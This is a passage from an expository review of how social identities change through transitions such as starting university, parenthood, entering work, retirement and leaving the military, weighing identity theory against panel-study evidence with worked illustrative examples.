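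If Maya leaves her old swimming club and joins the university team, this model counts one group lost and another gained. For Stryker, she has kept the same identity as a swimmer. For Ethier and Deaux, she has "remoored" that identity by attaching it to a new group. Survey questions about groups in general can't show whether a student who reports several new groups has taken on new identities or found new support for ones she already had.

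Iyer, Jetten and colleagues (2009), in *The more (and the more compatible) the merrier*, tested the model on people entering university. They questioned students before enrolment and during the first year, which gave them the early baseline that Ethier and Deaux and the freshman panel both lacked. Iyer and Jetten (2023) report in *Disadvantaged-group members’ experiences of life transitions* that the students from poorer backgrounds were less willing than better-off students to take on the identity of a university student. This was partly because they had belonged to fewer groups before university, and partly because they saw being a student as less compatible with the groups they already had. Those who nevertheless came to identify strongly as students reported higher well-being.

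Iyer and Jetten's review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much of the difference between richer and poorer students the old groups explain. Students who belonged to more groups may also differ in other ways. A teenager in an orchestra, a tennis club and a debating society probably has parents with money and time, may have visited several universities before applying, and may simply be outgoing.

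Even so, in both this study and Ethier and Deaux's, students who arrived with stronger or more numerous group ties found it easier to form new ones. An identity that depends on other people is therefore not purely a weakness in a move. The student loses daily contact with those people but may have learned from them how to find others.

Old groups sometimes reject people who leave, which may make those identities harder to keep. Iyer and Jetten describe a survey of Romanian and Moroccan immigrants in France, some of whom felt that people in their country of origin had rejected them for leaving. The more rejected they felt, the less they identified with that country and the more they favoured giving up its culture for that of France. A student whose school friends make fun of her for going to university might drop them for the same reason, even though she could easily stay in touch. Participants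 were surveyed only once, so the drift from their old culture may have come first and led them to notice more rejection.

### What makes identities compatible

Compatibility is harder to define than the number of groups, because identities can be compatible without being similar. Iyer and Jetten report a series of studies of Chinese migrants, some of whom had moved from the countryside to a large city in China and others to cities in Australia. Those with a clearer sense that their own group was distinct were more willing to take part in the society around them. The researchers' explanation is that people who are sure what makes their group different don't need to prove it by keeping apart. By that reasoning, Maya might find it easier to become a student if she saw that role as clearly distinct from being a daughter.

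Researchers usually ask people to judge for themselves how compatible their old and new identities are, but an unhappy student may judge everything about university to be incompatible with her old life. *A new look at capturing social identity compatibility in transition* (Smyth, Chong and Banas) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It counts the attributes a student associates with her new identity but not with an existing one. The more of these there are, the more work she should have to do to fit the new identity into her view of herself.

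Suppose Maya associates being a student with hard work, odd hours, curiosity and living independently. She already associates hard work and odd hours with swimming, and curiosity with her family. Only living independently is new, so by this measure a quarter of the student identity is new to her. For a student whose existing identities involve none of these attributes, all of it would be new. The measure captures how unfamiliar an identity is but not whether it conflicts with another, since two identities can share most of their attributes and still compete for time on the same evening.

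*From student to employee* provides more direct experimental evidence that compatibility has effects of its own. The researchers studied 269 employees who had once been students, leading some to see students and employees as compatible groups and others to see them as less compatible. Those led to see the groups as compatible integrated the two identities more and were less biased for or against either group. Because the researchers varied compatibility themselves, general unhappiness can't explain the difference.

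When the groups seemed incompatible, which identity people favoured depended on whether they had changed groups voluntarily. This may help to reconcile two findings about students. In Iyer and colleagues' research, students who found university incompatible with their old groups held back from the new identity, whereas in Ethier and Deaux's, students who felt that their ethnicity clashed with college life came to value the old identity less. The experiment does not show that choice explains this difference, since nearly all the students had chosen to go to university, but it does show that incompatibility alone doesn't determine which identity suffers. The employees in the experiment had already finished their transition, so a brief reminder of how two groups fit together may do less for someone who is still going through one.

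Whether nostalgia helps people also depends on how connected they feel to their past. In another experiment that Iyer and Jetten report, researchers varied how connected first-year students felt to their past selves, and separately made some of them nostalgic. Nostalgia increased well-being, confidence about academic work and interest in trying new things among students who felt connected to their past, but reduced all three among those who felt cut off from it. Looking through old photographs of the swimming club might therefore encourage Maya if she has found a team, but make her feel worse if she has not.

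### Do the benefits last?

The model of identity change competes with an older idea, the stress-buffering hypothesis, which holds that social support protects people from the harm of stress. In that hypothesis, people already have support before a stressful event and draw on it during the event. The newer model adds that moving can take away the support itself. Maya's team-mates can't comfort her about leaving home if the move has separated her from them.

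Praharso, Tear and Cruwys (2017), in *Stressful life transitions and wellbeing*, compared the two accounts. An earlier review had given them good reason to doubt the buffering hypothesis, as only 5% of 58 longitudinal tests supported it, about what would be expected by chance. In their first study, 165 adults imagined either moving to a new city for work or learning they had a serious illness. The second followed 79 international students through their first semester at university.

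Both studies gave little support to the buffering hypothesis. Students who lost social identities in the move later had lower well-being, as the newer model predicts. Praharso and colleagues argue that a transition is stressful mainly when people lose groups that were part of who they were. Similarly, some students in the freshman panel had identities that faded when they could not rebuild the relationships, but these two studies measured the effect on well-being rather than on salience.

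As in other studies of this kind, the loss of identity may be an early sign of the decline rather than its cause. A student who is becoming depressed may stop answering messages from home and stop thinking of herself as part of her old groups. The first study avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the imagined scenarios at random. But its results show how people expect to feel, and people who have never moved to a new city may be wrong about that.

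Griffin, Lebedová and colleagues (2024) found weaker results in a more recent test, *Identity change and the transition to university*. They surveyed 153 first-year students at an Irish university in their third and fourth weeks, and 79 of them again four months later. The students rated how strongly they had belonged to groups before university, how far they had stayed in those groups, and how far they had joined new ones.

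In October, students who had kept more groups were less depressed and more satisfied with life, as were students who had joined more new ones. But changes in the groups that students had kept or joined by February did not predict changes in their depression or life satisfaction, nor did they predict grades in June. The October results may therefore reflect mood, since a cheerful student is likely to rate both her life and her friendships more highly than a gloomy one.

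The researchers also measured how sharply the stress hormone cortisol rose after the students woke up. A larger rise is often taken as a sign that someone can cope with the day's demands, though the evidence is mixed. Students who had gained more groups by February had a larger rise. This was the only significant result of eight about change over time, and there would be about a one in three chance of getting at least one even if none of the eight effects were real. Only 38 students provided usable samples in February.

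Griffin and colleagues had enough students to detect medium or large effects but not small ones, so their results do not rule out a small benefit. Their paper also describes a 2021 study of international students by Tegan Cruwys and colleagues, in which keeping old groups predicted later life satisfaction but not mental health, and gaining new groups predicted neither.

Distance may explain part of the difference between the studies. Many of the Irish students could go home at weekends, see their old friends and play for their old teams. Keeping a group may have been so easy for them that it made little difference to how they felt. International students have to keep up their old groups across time zones, and can't easily go home to rejoin the ones they have lost. None of these studies compared students who lived near home with those who lived far away, but a panel study could do so by asking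 students how long the journey home takes and how often they make it.

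## Whether the order of identities changes, and for how long

Stryker's prediction is about the order of a person's identities, but most panel studies of students have tracked whether a single identity grew stronger or weaker. An identity can do either without changing its place in the order.

### Three kinds of change

In an invented survey, first-year students rate how readily they would mention each of five identities, on a scale from 1 to 5. In September their average ratings are 4.5 for friend, 4.3 for family member, 3.8 for student, 2.4 for national identity and 2.0 for religious identity. By March the religious average has risen to 2.3 and the others are unchanged. Religious identity has become more salient, but the order of the five identities is the same.

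Averages can also hide a change of order within one person. Suppose the survey had only three respondents:

| | National identity, both surveys | Religious identity, September | Religious identity, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoife | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Ciara | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The whole rise comes from Ben, whose religious identity has overtaken his national one. A researcher who looked only at the averages would report that the order of identities had stayed the same. The three students also rank the same relative to one another, with Ciara still the most ready to mention religion and Aoife the least.

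Researchers usually check this last kind of stability by correlating people's first and second answers. A high correlation means that people kept their positions relative to one another, but the order of identities within each person may still have changed completely. If all three religious ratings had risen by 0.6, religion would have overtaken nationality for every student, and the correlation would still be perfect. If Aoife and Ciara had instead exchanged religious ratings while Ben kept his, the average would have stayed at 2.0, but the students' ranking would have reversed.

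Order is also hard to measure reliably when two identities are nearly tied. Suppose each rating contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. A student whose true ratings matched the averages above would appear to swap friend and family between two surveys about 46% of the time, and student and national identity about 1% of the time, even if nothing had changed. Researchers who report that students reordered their identities therefore need to show that this happened more often than error alone would produce.

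An identity can also change in meaning while its strength and position stay the same. *Identity Change*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Riverside, followed the gender, ethnic and student identities of 1,514 undergraduates during the 2008–09 academic year. The meanings students attached to these identities moved towards how they believed others saw them (their reflected appraisals). If Maya arrives thinking of herself as a hard-working student but believes that her flatmates find her easy-going, she may come to see herself as more easy-going without mentioning that she is a student any more or less often.

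### Five identities in Northern Ireland

Cassidy and Trew (2004), in *Identity change in Northern Ireland*, tested Stryker's theory on the same five identities as the invented survey. Their 2001 paper was a longitudinal study of the move from school to college. For the 2004 study, they followed 124 young people through the transition to university, in two waves, and measured the salience of each identity and participants' interactional and affective commitment to it.

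Cassidy and Trew found that religious identity became more salient in absolute terms between the waves, but the relative salience of national and religious identities did not change. Researchers who measured only religious identity could easily have mistaken this increase for a reordering.

The low starting point of these identities may explain why. Cassidy and Trew's *Identities in Northern Ireland* reports an earlier survey of 216 students, in which national and religious identities had low salience and centrality compared with others. This was surprising because people often describe the conflict in Northern Ireland as a clash of these identities. A modest rise in an identity at the bottom of the order will rarely change its rank. In the invented survey, for example, religious identity would have to rise by more than 0.4 to pass national identity and by more than 1.8 to pass student identity.

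Salience might be low partly because people in Northern Ireland often guess each other's religion from a name or a school, so a student may have no need to mention it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the students also gave these identities low centrality, which doesn't depend on what they would tell a stranger.

Cassidy and Trew also used regression to test identity theory's account of these identities, and found some support for it. But for religious identity, the results suggested a difference between Catholics and Protestants. Stryker's basic model doesn't account for such a difference, because it predicts salience from the number and closeness of a person's ties, regardless of which group they belong to. The same number of religious ties may mean something different in each community. For example, a Catholic and a Protestant might each have ten friends from church, but colleagues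 and neighbours might also reinforce the religious identity of one of them every day without mentioning church.

The freshman panel showed that a stable order is not by itself evidence against identity theory. The regressions test the theory more directly than the comparison of averages does.

### Ethnic and racial identity

Larger panel studies have followed ethnic or racial identity across the same transition. None measured salience in Stryker's sense, and each concentrated on one identity, so none could detect a change in the order of identities. They do show how much individual change a flat average can conceal. The nearly constant average among Ethier and Deaux's Hispanic students had already raised this possibility.

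Researchers surveyed 309 Black students at three predominantly white public universities in the American Midwest, in the autumn of their first year and again the following spring or summer. They asked how important being Black was to the students' view of themselves (called prominence in identity theory), how proud the students were of being Black, and how favourably the students thought other people regarded Black people. The researchers then used a statistical method to group the students by the pattern of their scores across the two surveys.

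| Scale from 1 to 7 | Average | Group that rose | Group that fell | Groups that stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.22, then 5.09 | None | 205 students (5.20 to 5.00) | 59 high, 45 low |
| Pride | 5.79, then 5.58 | 114 students (5.51 to 5.90) | 44 students (6.55 to 4.15) | 93 high, 58 low |
| Others' regard | 3.39, then 3.39 | 167 students (2.83 to 3.12) | 102 students (5.02 to 4.58) | 40 low |

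Random error could explain the opposite changes that appear to cancel out in the last row. The students who began above the average came down towards it, and most of those who began below it went up. Random error produces this pattern because a student who happens to answer unusually high in the autumn will probably answer lower in the spring. The 2.4-point fall in pride among 44 students is harder to explain this way because it is so large. But the method grouped these students because they had scored high and then low, so the sorting accounts for part of the drop.

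The group labels also make the students in each group seem more alike than they were. In the group of 205 students labeled as seeing race become less important, the average drop was only 0.2 points. A rough calculation from the published test result suggests that individual changes in this group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, scores fell for a little over half of the group and rose for most of the rest. The table therefore does not show that two-thirds of the students came to see race as less important.

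Students for whom race stayed unimportant reported more white friends than those for whom it stayed important, and were less inclined to think that students at their university valued interracial friendships. Students whose pride stayed high saw the campus as more welcoming of such friendships than those whose pride fell or stayed low, but also reported more racial discrimination. The researchers suggest that very proud students may have responded to discrimination by emphasising what was good about their group.

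The direction of these effects is uncertain because students reported all their campus experiences in the second survey. Racial identity probably influenced friendships to some extent, since students who rated race as less important in the autumn reported more white friends in the spring. The opposite order fits discrimination a little better, because discrimination had no detectable association with the importance of race in the autumn but was associated with its importance at the end of the year. But discrimination did not distinguish the three groups in the first row of the table, so it can't explain why race stayed important to some students and mattered less to others.

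### Searching, taking part and belonging

Other panels disagree partly because they measured different parts of ethnic identity. *Change in Ethnic Identity Across the College Transition* (Tsai and Fuligni, 2010) followed 458 students from Los Angeles high schools, first in their final year and then two years later. It measured ethnic search (how much people try to find out about their ethnic group) and ethnic belonging (how attached they feel to it). Search declined, while belonging did not change detectably in the sample as a whole.

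One of the search questions asked students whether they had spent time trying to find out more about their group's history and customs. Someone who had done this by 17 has still done it at 20, so an answer to the literal question can't change from yes to no. Students presumably answered with recent months in mind. If so, a fall in search may mean that they had found out what they wanted to know, which need not weaken the identity.

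In *Ethnic-Racial Identity Developmental Trajectories Across the Transition to College*, Sladek, Gusman and Doane (2023) surveyed 206 Latino adolescents five times over three years, beginning before college. They found that exploration of ethnic identity increased, which appears to contradict the decline. Resolution, or how clear people are about what the identity means to them, started high and stayed level on average. The two panels may differ because they measured exploration differently. According to Reinholdsson, Frisén and Syed (2026), in *The development and adaptive function of ethnic‐racial identity*, Sladek and colleagues asked about taking part in the group's activities, while Tsai and Fuligni asked about searching for the identity's meaning. A student who joins a Mexican dance group in her first term might well take part in more activities while searching less for meaning.

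In the Los Angeles panel, the share of students whose preferred ethnic label included the word "American" also did not change significantly overall, but it rose from 48% to 58% among women and fell from 51% to 44% among men.

The Los Angeles students also provide some evidence that losing contact with home is not the main cause of change. If it were, students who stayed with their parents should have changed least. But ethnic search fell by 0.56 points on a five-point scale at two-year colleges, where 88% of students lived with their parents, and by only 0.19 points at four-year colleges, where 77% lived away. Tsai and Fuligni found that living away from home made no detectable difference after they accounted for the type of college.

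Taking part in organised activities did help explain the difference. At four-year colleges 57% of students took part in at least one, against 23% at two-year colleges, and controlling for participation reduced the estimated effect of college type on search by about 30%. The activities did not have to be ethnic ones, which very few students joined. Ethier and Deaux, by contrast, found that Hispanic activities mattered, but they studied identification rather than search. Tsai and Fuligni measured activities and later search in the same survey, so students may also have joined activities because they were already curious about themselves and other people.

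### Lasting change or a return to the usual level

If a third round of the invented survey, a year later, again puts the religious average at 2.3, the change has lasted. If the average is back at 2.0, the move raised salience only temporarily. Researchers cannot tell which happened from two waves, so the rise in religious salience in Northern Ireland could have been lasting or temporary.

Sociologists who study attitudes have proposed two models of how people's survey answers change. In the active updating model, a person who learns something new changes her view and keeps the new view until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, and her answers vary around it because of temporary influences such as a bad week or a recent news story.

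With three waves, the two models predict different correlations. Suppose answers in neighbouring waves correlate at 0.6. If each person has a fixed baseline and the rest is temporary, the first and third waves should also correlate at 0.6, because any two waves share only the baseline. If people update and keep no separate baseline, that correlation should fall to 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), because changes carry forward and accumulate. Measurement error makes the models harder to tell apart. If a fifth of the variation in every answer is error, updating can produce correlations of 0.6 between neighbouring waves and 0.45 between the first and third.

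In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used structural equation models to compare the two accounts on more than 500 questions from three-wave panels of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Most answers fitted settled dispositions, which Vaisey and Kiley believe people develop before adulthood. They found stronger evidence for such dispositions than earlier work had.

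Most of those questions concern attitudes, and salience may not behave the same way. In Stryker's theory, the salience of a person's identities depends on the people she spends time with, while her view of capital punishment need not. Most adults in a national survey are also not in the middle of a major move. If their friends, jobs and families stay much the same for several years, Stryker's theory, too, predicts answers that hover around a stable level, so the settled pattern could come from settled surroundings.

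If dispositions settle before adulthood, 18-year-old students are near the end of the period when lasting change is common, and some may still be in it. The General Social Survey interviews only adults, so it can't show how the same people answered at 15 or 17.

The method does carry over, and so does some caution about any change that researchers have seen only once. Comparing correlations would work for salience as well as for attitudes, provided a panel had at least three waves, but it would not detect a change that affected everyone equally. If a move permanently raised every student's religious rating by 0.3, their relative positions and all the correlations would stay the same. Researchers would need to look at the averages too.

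Neither model describes an identity that lasts only as long as the ties that support it, as in the climbing example. If Maya kept her swimmer identity near the top for three years on the university team and lost it within months of graduating, repeated surveys would show a stable level and then a fall, but researchers could explain both only if they had also recorded her ties. The summer after the first year might allow an earlier test, because many students go home and spend several weeks among their old friends.

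### A dip after leaving school

Reinholdsson and colleagues' Swedish panel is one of the few that surveyed people before a transition and twice after it. In spring 2023 the researchers surveyed 674 pupils two to three months before they finished upper secondary school, and they repeated the survey six and twelve months later. Some of the pupils went on to study and others to work.

In the whole sample, the sense of belonging to one's ethnic group fell over the first six months and then partly recovered. The recovery came from the majority, those who described themselves only as Swedish. Among young people with another background, belonging fell by an estimated 0.15 points on a four-point scale and was still at that level when the study ended. The researchers suggest that some may have lost friends of the same background when they left school, though they did not measure this.

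Clarity about the identity, by contrast, barely changed in the first six months and rose in the next six. A study that ended with the first survey after graduation would have missed this increase. Individuals hardly differed in how their clarity changed over the year, so they largely kept their positions relative to one another.

There were also temporary changes. In waves when people felt more belonging than usual for them, they also tended to be more satisfied with life than usual. The settled dispositions model describes this kind of fluctuation, but one year is too short to establish anyone's usual level with much confidence, and only about 190 people gave usable answers in all three waves.

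### What student panels lack

Few panels of students have a measurement from before arrival. The freshman panel, Ethier and Deaux's interviews and the survey of Black students all began after the move. The Los Angeles and Swedish researchers and Sladek and colleagues began earlier, but none measured salience. Even a survey in the last months of school may come too late for a true baseline. Christiaens, Becht and colleagues (2023) point out in *Educational identity statuses* that adolescents choose their academic track and vocational direction around this transition. A pupil who accepted a university place in March may already talk about herself as a future student in May and see less of friends who are staying behind.

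Most panels also lack a comparison group of people who stayed at home. Without one, researchers can't separate the effects of moving from those of getting older. Studies of ethnic identity during high school, before students move, are not a reliable guide to what would have happened without a move, because their findings conflict. Tsai and Fuligni list two that found an increase, one that found a decrease and two that found no change, one of which is *Change in Ethnic Identity across the High School Years* (Kiang, Witkow and colleagues, 2010). Tsai and Fuligni's own follow-up reached 67 people who had not gone to college, too few for the comparisons they wanted to make by ethnicity, gender and generation. The Swedish sample included young people on several paths, but the researchers did not test whether the paths explained the changes.

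A comparison group would help even if its members differed from students in other ways, since researchers could compare how much each group changed. If religious salience rose by 0.3 among those who moved and by 0.2 among those who stayed, only 0.1 of the rise would be a plausible effect of moving. But people who stay at home can lose relationships too. If Maya and two of her three school friends move away after finishing school, the third friend loses daily contact with all of them. Her identity as a friend may become less salient even though she hasn't moved, and the comparison would then underestimate how much losing ties can affect salience.

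Researchers have tracked other measures beyond the first year more often than salience. *Ethnic and university identities across the college years* draws on surveys at the end of every year of college, although the first came almost a year after students arrived. Brown and Papp (2025), in *Evidence for College Students’ Decreasing Sense of Belonging over Time*, followed 355 students and found that their sense of belonging at their institution declined during college, more steeply among students from minority racial and ethnic groups. Belonging is different from salience, since a student can feel less at home at a university and still tell everyone she meets that she studies there. But the decline is a reason not to assume that an attachment formed in the first term will keep growing.

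Longer studies also lose more people. Of the Black students who answered the first survey, 57% answered the second, and 35% of the Swedish sample remained after a year. In Sweden, those who felt they belonged more strongly to their ethnic group before graduation were less likely to take the final survey. In Los Angeles, where 71% returned after two years, those who dropped out had not differed in ethnic identity at the start. That reduces the risk of bias but doesn't rule it out, because the students whose lives have changed most may be the hardest to reach.

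## Marriage, parenthood, work and the loss of a role

Moving to college changes the people around a student but takes away few of her roles. Maya is still a daughter and a friend after she moves. Adult transitions more often add a role, as marriage, parenthood and a first job do, or end one, as retirement, divorce and widowhood do.

Changes in the identities a person already had are a better test of Stryker's theory than the salience of an identity that comes with a new role, which has no earlier score for comparison. A man without children can't say how readily he tells strangers that he is a father, so after his daughter is born, researchers can see where the father identity ranks in his salience hierarchy but not how it has changed. If fatherhood takes up the Saturdays he used to spend at the golf club, his golfer identity should become less salient, and the drop should be larger than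 for a new father who still sees his golfing friends. Testing this requires measuring several identities before and after the child arrives, which few studies of adults have done.

### Becoming a parent

In 1991 the sociologists Nuttbrock and Freudiger tested Stryker's theory on first-time mothers. They linked a salient and prominent mother identity to what the women did as mothers, such as making sacrifices. Stets and Serpe class the study as a cross-sectional survey, meaning the researchers questioned the women only once. The result is consistent with the theory's claim that salience affects behaviour, but it can't show whether the salience or the behaviour came first, where the mother identity entered the salience order, or which identities it pushed down.

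The mother identity can also become salient before the child is born. In *Transition to Motherhood During First Pregnancy*, Marzoni interviewed 60 women expecting their first baby and treated pregnancy as a period in which a woman redefines herself as a mother. She examined how family background, social position and the experience of pregnancy affected the salience of the identity. A pregnant woman already has some of the social ties that go with being a mother, since she sees a midwife, may attend a class with other expectant parents, and has relatives who ask about the baby. Like a survey of school-leavers who have already accepted a university place, a survey in late pregnancy is therefore not a clean baseline.

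In one panel study, researchers in Wisconsin measured the salience of parents' work and family identities at four points, from the fifth month of pregnancy to a year after the birth. They also asked the 205 first-time and 198 experienced mothers and fathers about their attitudes to gender roles and who did which household tasks. In general, parents became more traditional in their attitudes and behaviour after the birth.

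The experienced parents are a useful comparison group because they had the same broken nights as the first-time parents but already held the role. Most student panels lack such a group. If the order of identities changed only among first-time parents, the new role would be a more likely cause than the work of caring for a baby. However, the general finding is about attitudes and housework, which can change while the order of identities stays the same. A mother who takes on more of the housework, and comes to think this is right, may still mention her job to new acquaintances before her children.

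The effect of family ties on the salience of a family identity may also differ between groups. Stets and Serpe describe a 2003 study in which Timothy Owens and Serpe compared Latino, White and Black Americans. Among Latinos, both the number and the closeness of family ties influenced how salient the family identity was. Among White and Black respondents, self-esteem influenced it instead. If the effect of ties does differ in this way, a baby who brings grandparents and cousins into daily life might raise the salience of the family identity much more in some families than in others. But a survey can miss a real effect of ties if nearly everyone in a group has about the same number, because there are then too few people with more or fewer ties to compare.

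### Settling on a career

*Shaping who we are* (Den Boer, De Moor and Reitz, 2024) followed 298 young adults in the Netherlands through the move from university to work. The participants were 24.6 years old on average and answered five surveys over two years.

The researchers used "commitment" to mean settling on an identity choice, here a career, which is not what Stryker meant by the term. Besides commitment, they measured exploration in depth (thinking over that choice and finding out more about it) and ruminative exploration (going over the options repeatedly without deciding).

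None of these measures counts relationships. If Maya left university certain that she wanted to be an accountant but had never met one, she would be highly committed in den Boer's sense and hardly committed at all in Stryker's. An accountant who has lunch with the same twenty fellow accountants every day, but spends his evenings applying for other jobs, would be committed only in Stryker's sense.

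On average, the graduates ruminated less about their future as the transition went on. This resembles the decline in ethnic search among the Los Angeles students. People who have started a job have less reason to keep wondering which job to look for, so the drop in rumination doesn't show that being an employee has become a larger part of who they are. The graduates also aged two years during the study, and people may worry less about their options as they get older, whether or not they start work.

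People differed in how their commitment and exploration in depth changed. The researchers tested whether these differences were related to how strongly people thought the transition had affected them, or to how closely they connected an earlier turning point in their lives with who they were. Neither predicted who would change.

Graduates who described that earlier turning point as one they had steered themselves were more settled on a career at the first survey and had explored it in more depth. This association is between starting levels, so its direction is unclear. A sense of control may help people choose a career, or people who have found a career they like may remember their lives as better planned than they were.

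### Does a new role change personality?

Young adults tend to become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. The psychologist Brent Roberts and his colleagues proposed social investment theory, which attributes these changes to the roles people take on at around that age. A new employee has to get up early, meet deadlines and be polite to colleagues. If she is committed to the job, she makes the effort, her colleagues respond well, and the new behaviour gradually becomes part of her personality.

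Den Boer, Klimstra and colleagues (2019) tested this theory in *Personality Maturation during the Transition to Working Life*, using data from 2004, 2005 and 2010. All the participants were in education in 2004 and 2005. By 2010, 226 had left education for work, 387 were combining work with study, and 287 were still only studying. Participants rated how well adjectives such as "systematic" and "sympathetic" described them, from 1 to 7.

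| | Entered work | Combined work and study | Still studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age in 2004 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Conscientiousness, 2004 and 2010 | 4.27, then 4.90 | 4.16, then 4.56 | 4.07, then 4.54 |
| Agreeableness, 2004 and 2010 | 5.55, then 5.89 | 5.44, then 5.77 | 5.46, then 5.74 |
| Emotional stability, 2004 and 2010 | 4.51, then 4.61 | 4.59, then 4.58 | 4.52, then 4.54 |

Those who entered work gained most in conscientiousness, but they were also older, and more of them had taken vocational courses. After adjusting for age, education and parents' education, the researchers found no notable difference between the groups in any of the five traits measured. Even before these adjustments, people who combined work with study gained slightly less conscientiousness than those who only studied (0.40 points against 0.47), although under the theory they should have gained more.

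The study was large enough to rule out a big effect of entering work but not a small one. A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations, without the adjustments, suggests that those who entered work may have gained anywhere from no more conscientiousness than those who stayed in education to a third of a point more. Den Boer and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find effects of starting work, but on different traits. In one, people who began their first job became more conscientious, and in the other, those who started work became more emotionally stable.

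The researchers also asked those with jobs how committed they were to their work, with statements such as "my work gives me certainty in life". People who were more committed had become somewhat more open to experience, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers tested only openness and extraversion this way, because people differed too little in how much they had changed on the other traits. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether committed employees become more conscientious, which seems the most plausible part of the theory.

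Commitment to work in 2010 correlated with conscientiousness in the same year (0.23), but also with conscientiousness in 2005 (0.16), when all the participants were still in education. Some of the link must therefore come from conscientious people becoming committed employees, which a survey done only in 2010 would have missed.

*Do experiences during the transition to working life Matter* (den Boer, Klimstra and Denissen, 2023), a later study, found similar results. It used six waves of data to compare students who did an internship with those who did not. Neither students' commitment to their education nor their mastery of the transition, judged by their grades and the fit between their degree and job, explained whose personality changed. Interns became less extraverted, but the internship was not linked to change in any other trait.

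These findings limit claims that a new role changes people's traits, but they do not test identity salience. A trait is a general tendency, such as being organised at work and at home. A new nurse may mention her job to everyone she meets without becoming more organised.

The Dutch studies are still useful to identity theory because they suggest that entering work makes people at most modestly more extraverted or conscientious. A large increase in those traits could have explained why people began to talk about their jobs, but a modest one would not easily explain a marked rise in the salience of the worker identity.

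That rise would be difficult to measure because, as den Boer and colleagues explain, a person's commitment to school becomes a commitment to work, so researchers can't ask the same question before and after the move. They suggest asking about something broader that exists at both times, such as a career path. For salience, that would mean asking a student nurse how readily she would say that she is in nursing, and asking her again once she has qualified. Her answers would be comparable, although she may mean something different by being in nursing each time.

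### When a role ends

A retired chemistry teacher no longer has pupils, and no one expects her to teach. By Serpe and Stryker's definition, her role identity ended with the job, even if she still thinks of herself as a teacher. The usual salience question also becomes ambiguous, because if she tells a new neighbour that she taught chemistry for thirty years, she has brought up the identity, but only as something she used to be.

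People's profession seems to remain important to their identity after they retire. *Change and persistence of personal identities after the transition to retirement* (2010) compared 443 retired and 349 working people in Switzerland, aged between 58 and 70. Participants rated how important things such as their profession, family roles and personal values were to their description of themselves. Whether someone had retired did not predict how important they rated their profession.

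This compares two groups at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's rating changed. People who care most about their work may put off retiring, which would make the working group rate it higher. The groups did not differ, so either this was not happening or retirement had made the profession seem more important to some retirees. Also, the ratings measure prominence, which can hold steady while salience falls.

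A panel study that followed older workers through their first two years of retirement comes closer to a test. The identities they held before retiring influenced how well they adjusted at first and how their adjustment changed later. Their earlier worker identity still influenced their self-esteem after two years, and the effects of some identities differed between men and women. This shows that an identity can still have effects after the role ends. But the researchers used identity to predict adjustment and self-esteem, so these results don't establish whether the identity itself became less salient.

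How long an occupational identity lasts may depend on how much of the work a person can continue after leaving the job. A retired historian can still read and write about the Reformation, while a retired train driver can no longer drive trains. In interviews, recently retired academics commonly kept and adapted parts of their old identity, and less commonly searched actively for new connections. Ethier and Deaux's Hispanic students, in contrast, built new supports on campus. If the academics kept their identities mainly through activities like reading and writing, this would support Serpe's argument that thinking and planning can sustain an identity. But many of them probably also kept in touch with former colleagues, and those ties may have been enough to sustain their identities.

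Some people lose a role without choosing to. Among workers who lost their jobs, those who had been more committed to the organisation experienced more disruption to their identity. Commitment here means emotional attachment to an employer. This is closer to Stryker's affective commitment than to settling on a career, but it doesn't measure ties to particular people. Older workers tend to be more attached to their employers, so losing a job at 58 may disrupt a person's identity more than losing one at 28.

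Haslam, Lam and colleagues (2023) also studied retirement over time in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Role of Social Identity in Supporting Health*. They were interested in group membership, as in the Social Identity Model of Identity Change. Their outcomes were health and well-being, so they too were not testing the order of identities.

Stets and Serpe name divorce and the loss of a loved one among the events that alter identities, but they cite no panel studies of either. The theory predicts that when the same people appear in several of a person's circles, losing a position in one threatens her relationships in the others. A woman who works in her husband's family business and spends weekends with friends they made as a couple could lose colleagues, friends and in-laws in a divorce.

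If her husband died instead, the same people might still treat her as his wife. Her in-laws would still invite her at Christmas, and friends would talk to her about him. On Stryker's account, the wife identity should stay salient longer after a death than after a divorce, even if the marriage had been equally close. Grief could produce the same difference, because a widow may often talk about her husband regardless of how many people still treat her as his wife. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare widows who had kept these ties with widows who had lost them.

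### Veterans returning to civilian life

Soldiers who leave the armed forces lose a role, a daily routine and most of their colleagues at once. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson based his theory of identity partly on his work with veterans of the Second World War, many of whom could not connect who they were before the war with who they were after it. These veterans tended to have more trouble at work and in their families than the others.

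Mitchell (2018), in *Investigating Identity and Social Support Among Veterans Transitioning to Civilian Life*, examined whether such disruption predicts how veterans fare. She used data from 244 veterans in a study of expressive writing, in which people write about their experiences to help them cope. The veterans wrote four times in the first ten days. At the start and again three and six months later, they reported their social support, post-traumatic stress symptoms, life satisfaction and difficulty readjusting.

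Mitchell and her assistants read the veterans' writing and identified four types of identity disruption: losing a sense of meaning and purpose, feeling cut off from past or future selves, being unable to function in their roles, and losing their sense of worth. Veterans who described any of these were slightly younger on average, at 37 rather than 40.

Contrary to Mitchell's hypothesis, veterans who wrote about identity disruption did not have poorer mental health or less social support. The changes and continuities in their circumstances, and the mental-health concerns they expressed, better indicated how they fared. By contrast, Praharso and colleagues found that international students who lost social identities had lower well-being afterward. The findings may differ because Praharso and colleagues studied the loss of group memberships, which Mitchell might have counted as a change in circumstances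 rather than as identity disruption.

In a further analysis not planned in advance, Mitchell found that veterans who described disruption were more likely to write that civilian life lacked structure. Stets and Serpe count the military among "closed" settings, which leave people little choice about which identity to act on. A soldier on a base, for example, rarely has a free afternoon to spend as either a father or a golfer. After discharge he must make that choice every day, and he may have few civilian relationships to help him make it.

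The method may have missed some disruption. A veteran who wrote about money or a bad back in all four sessions would not have counted as disrupted, however lost he felt. The writing was also meant to help, so it may have eased some of the problems it revealed.

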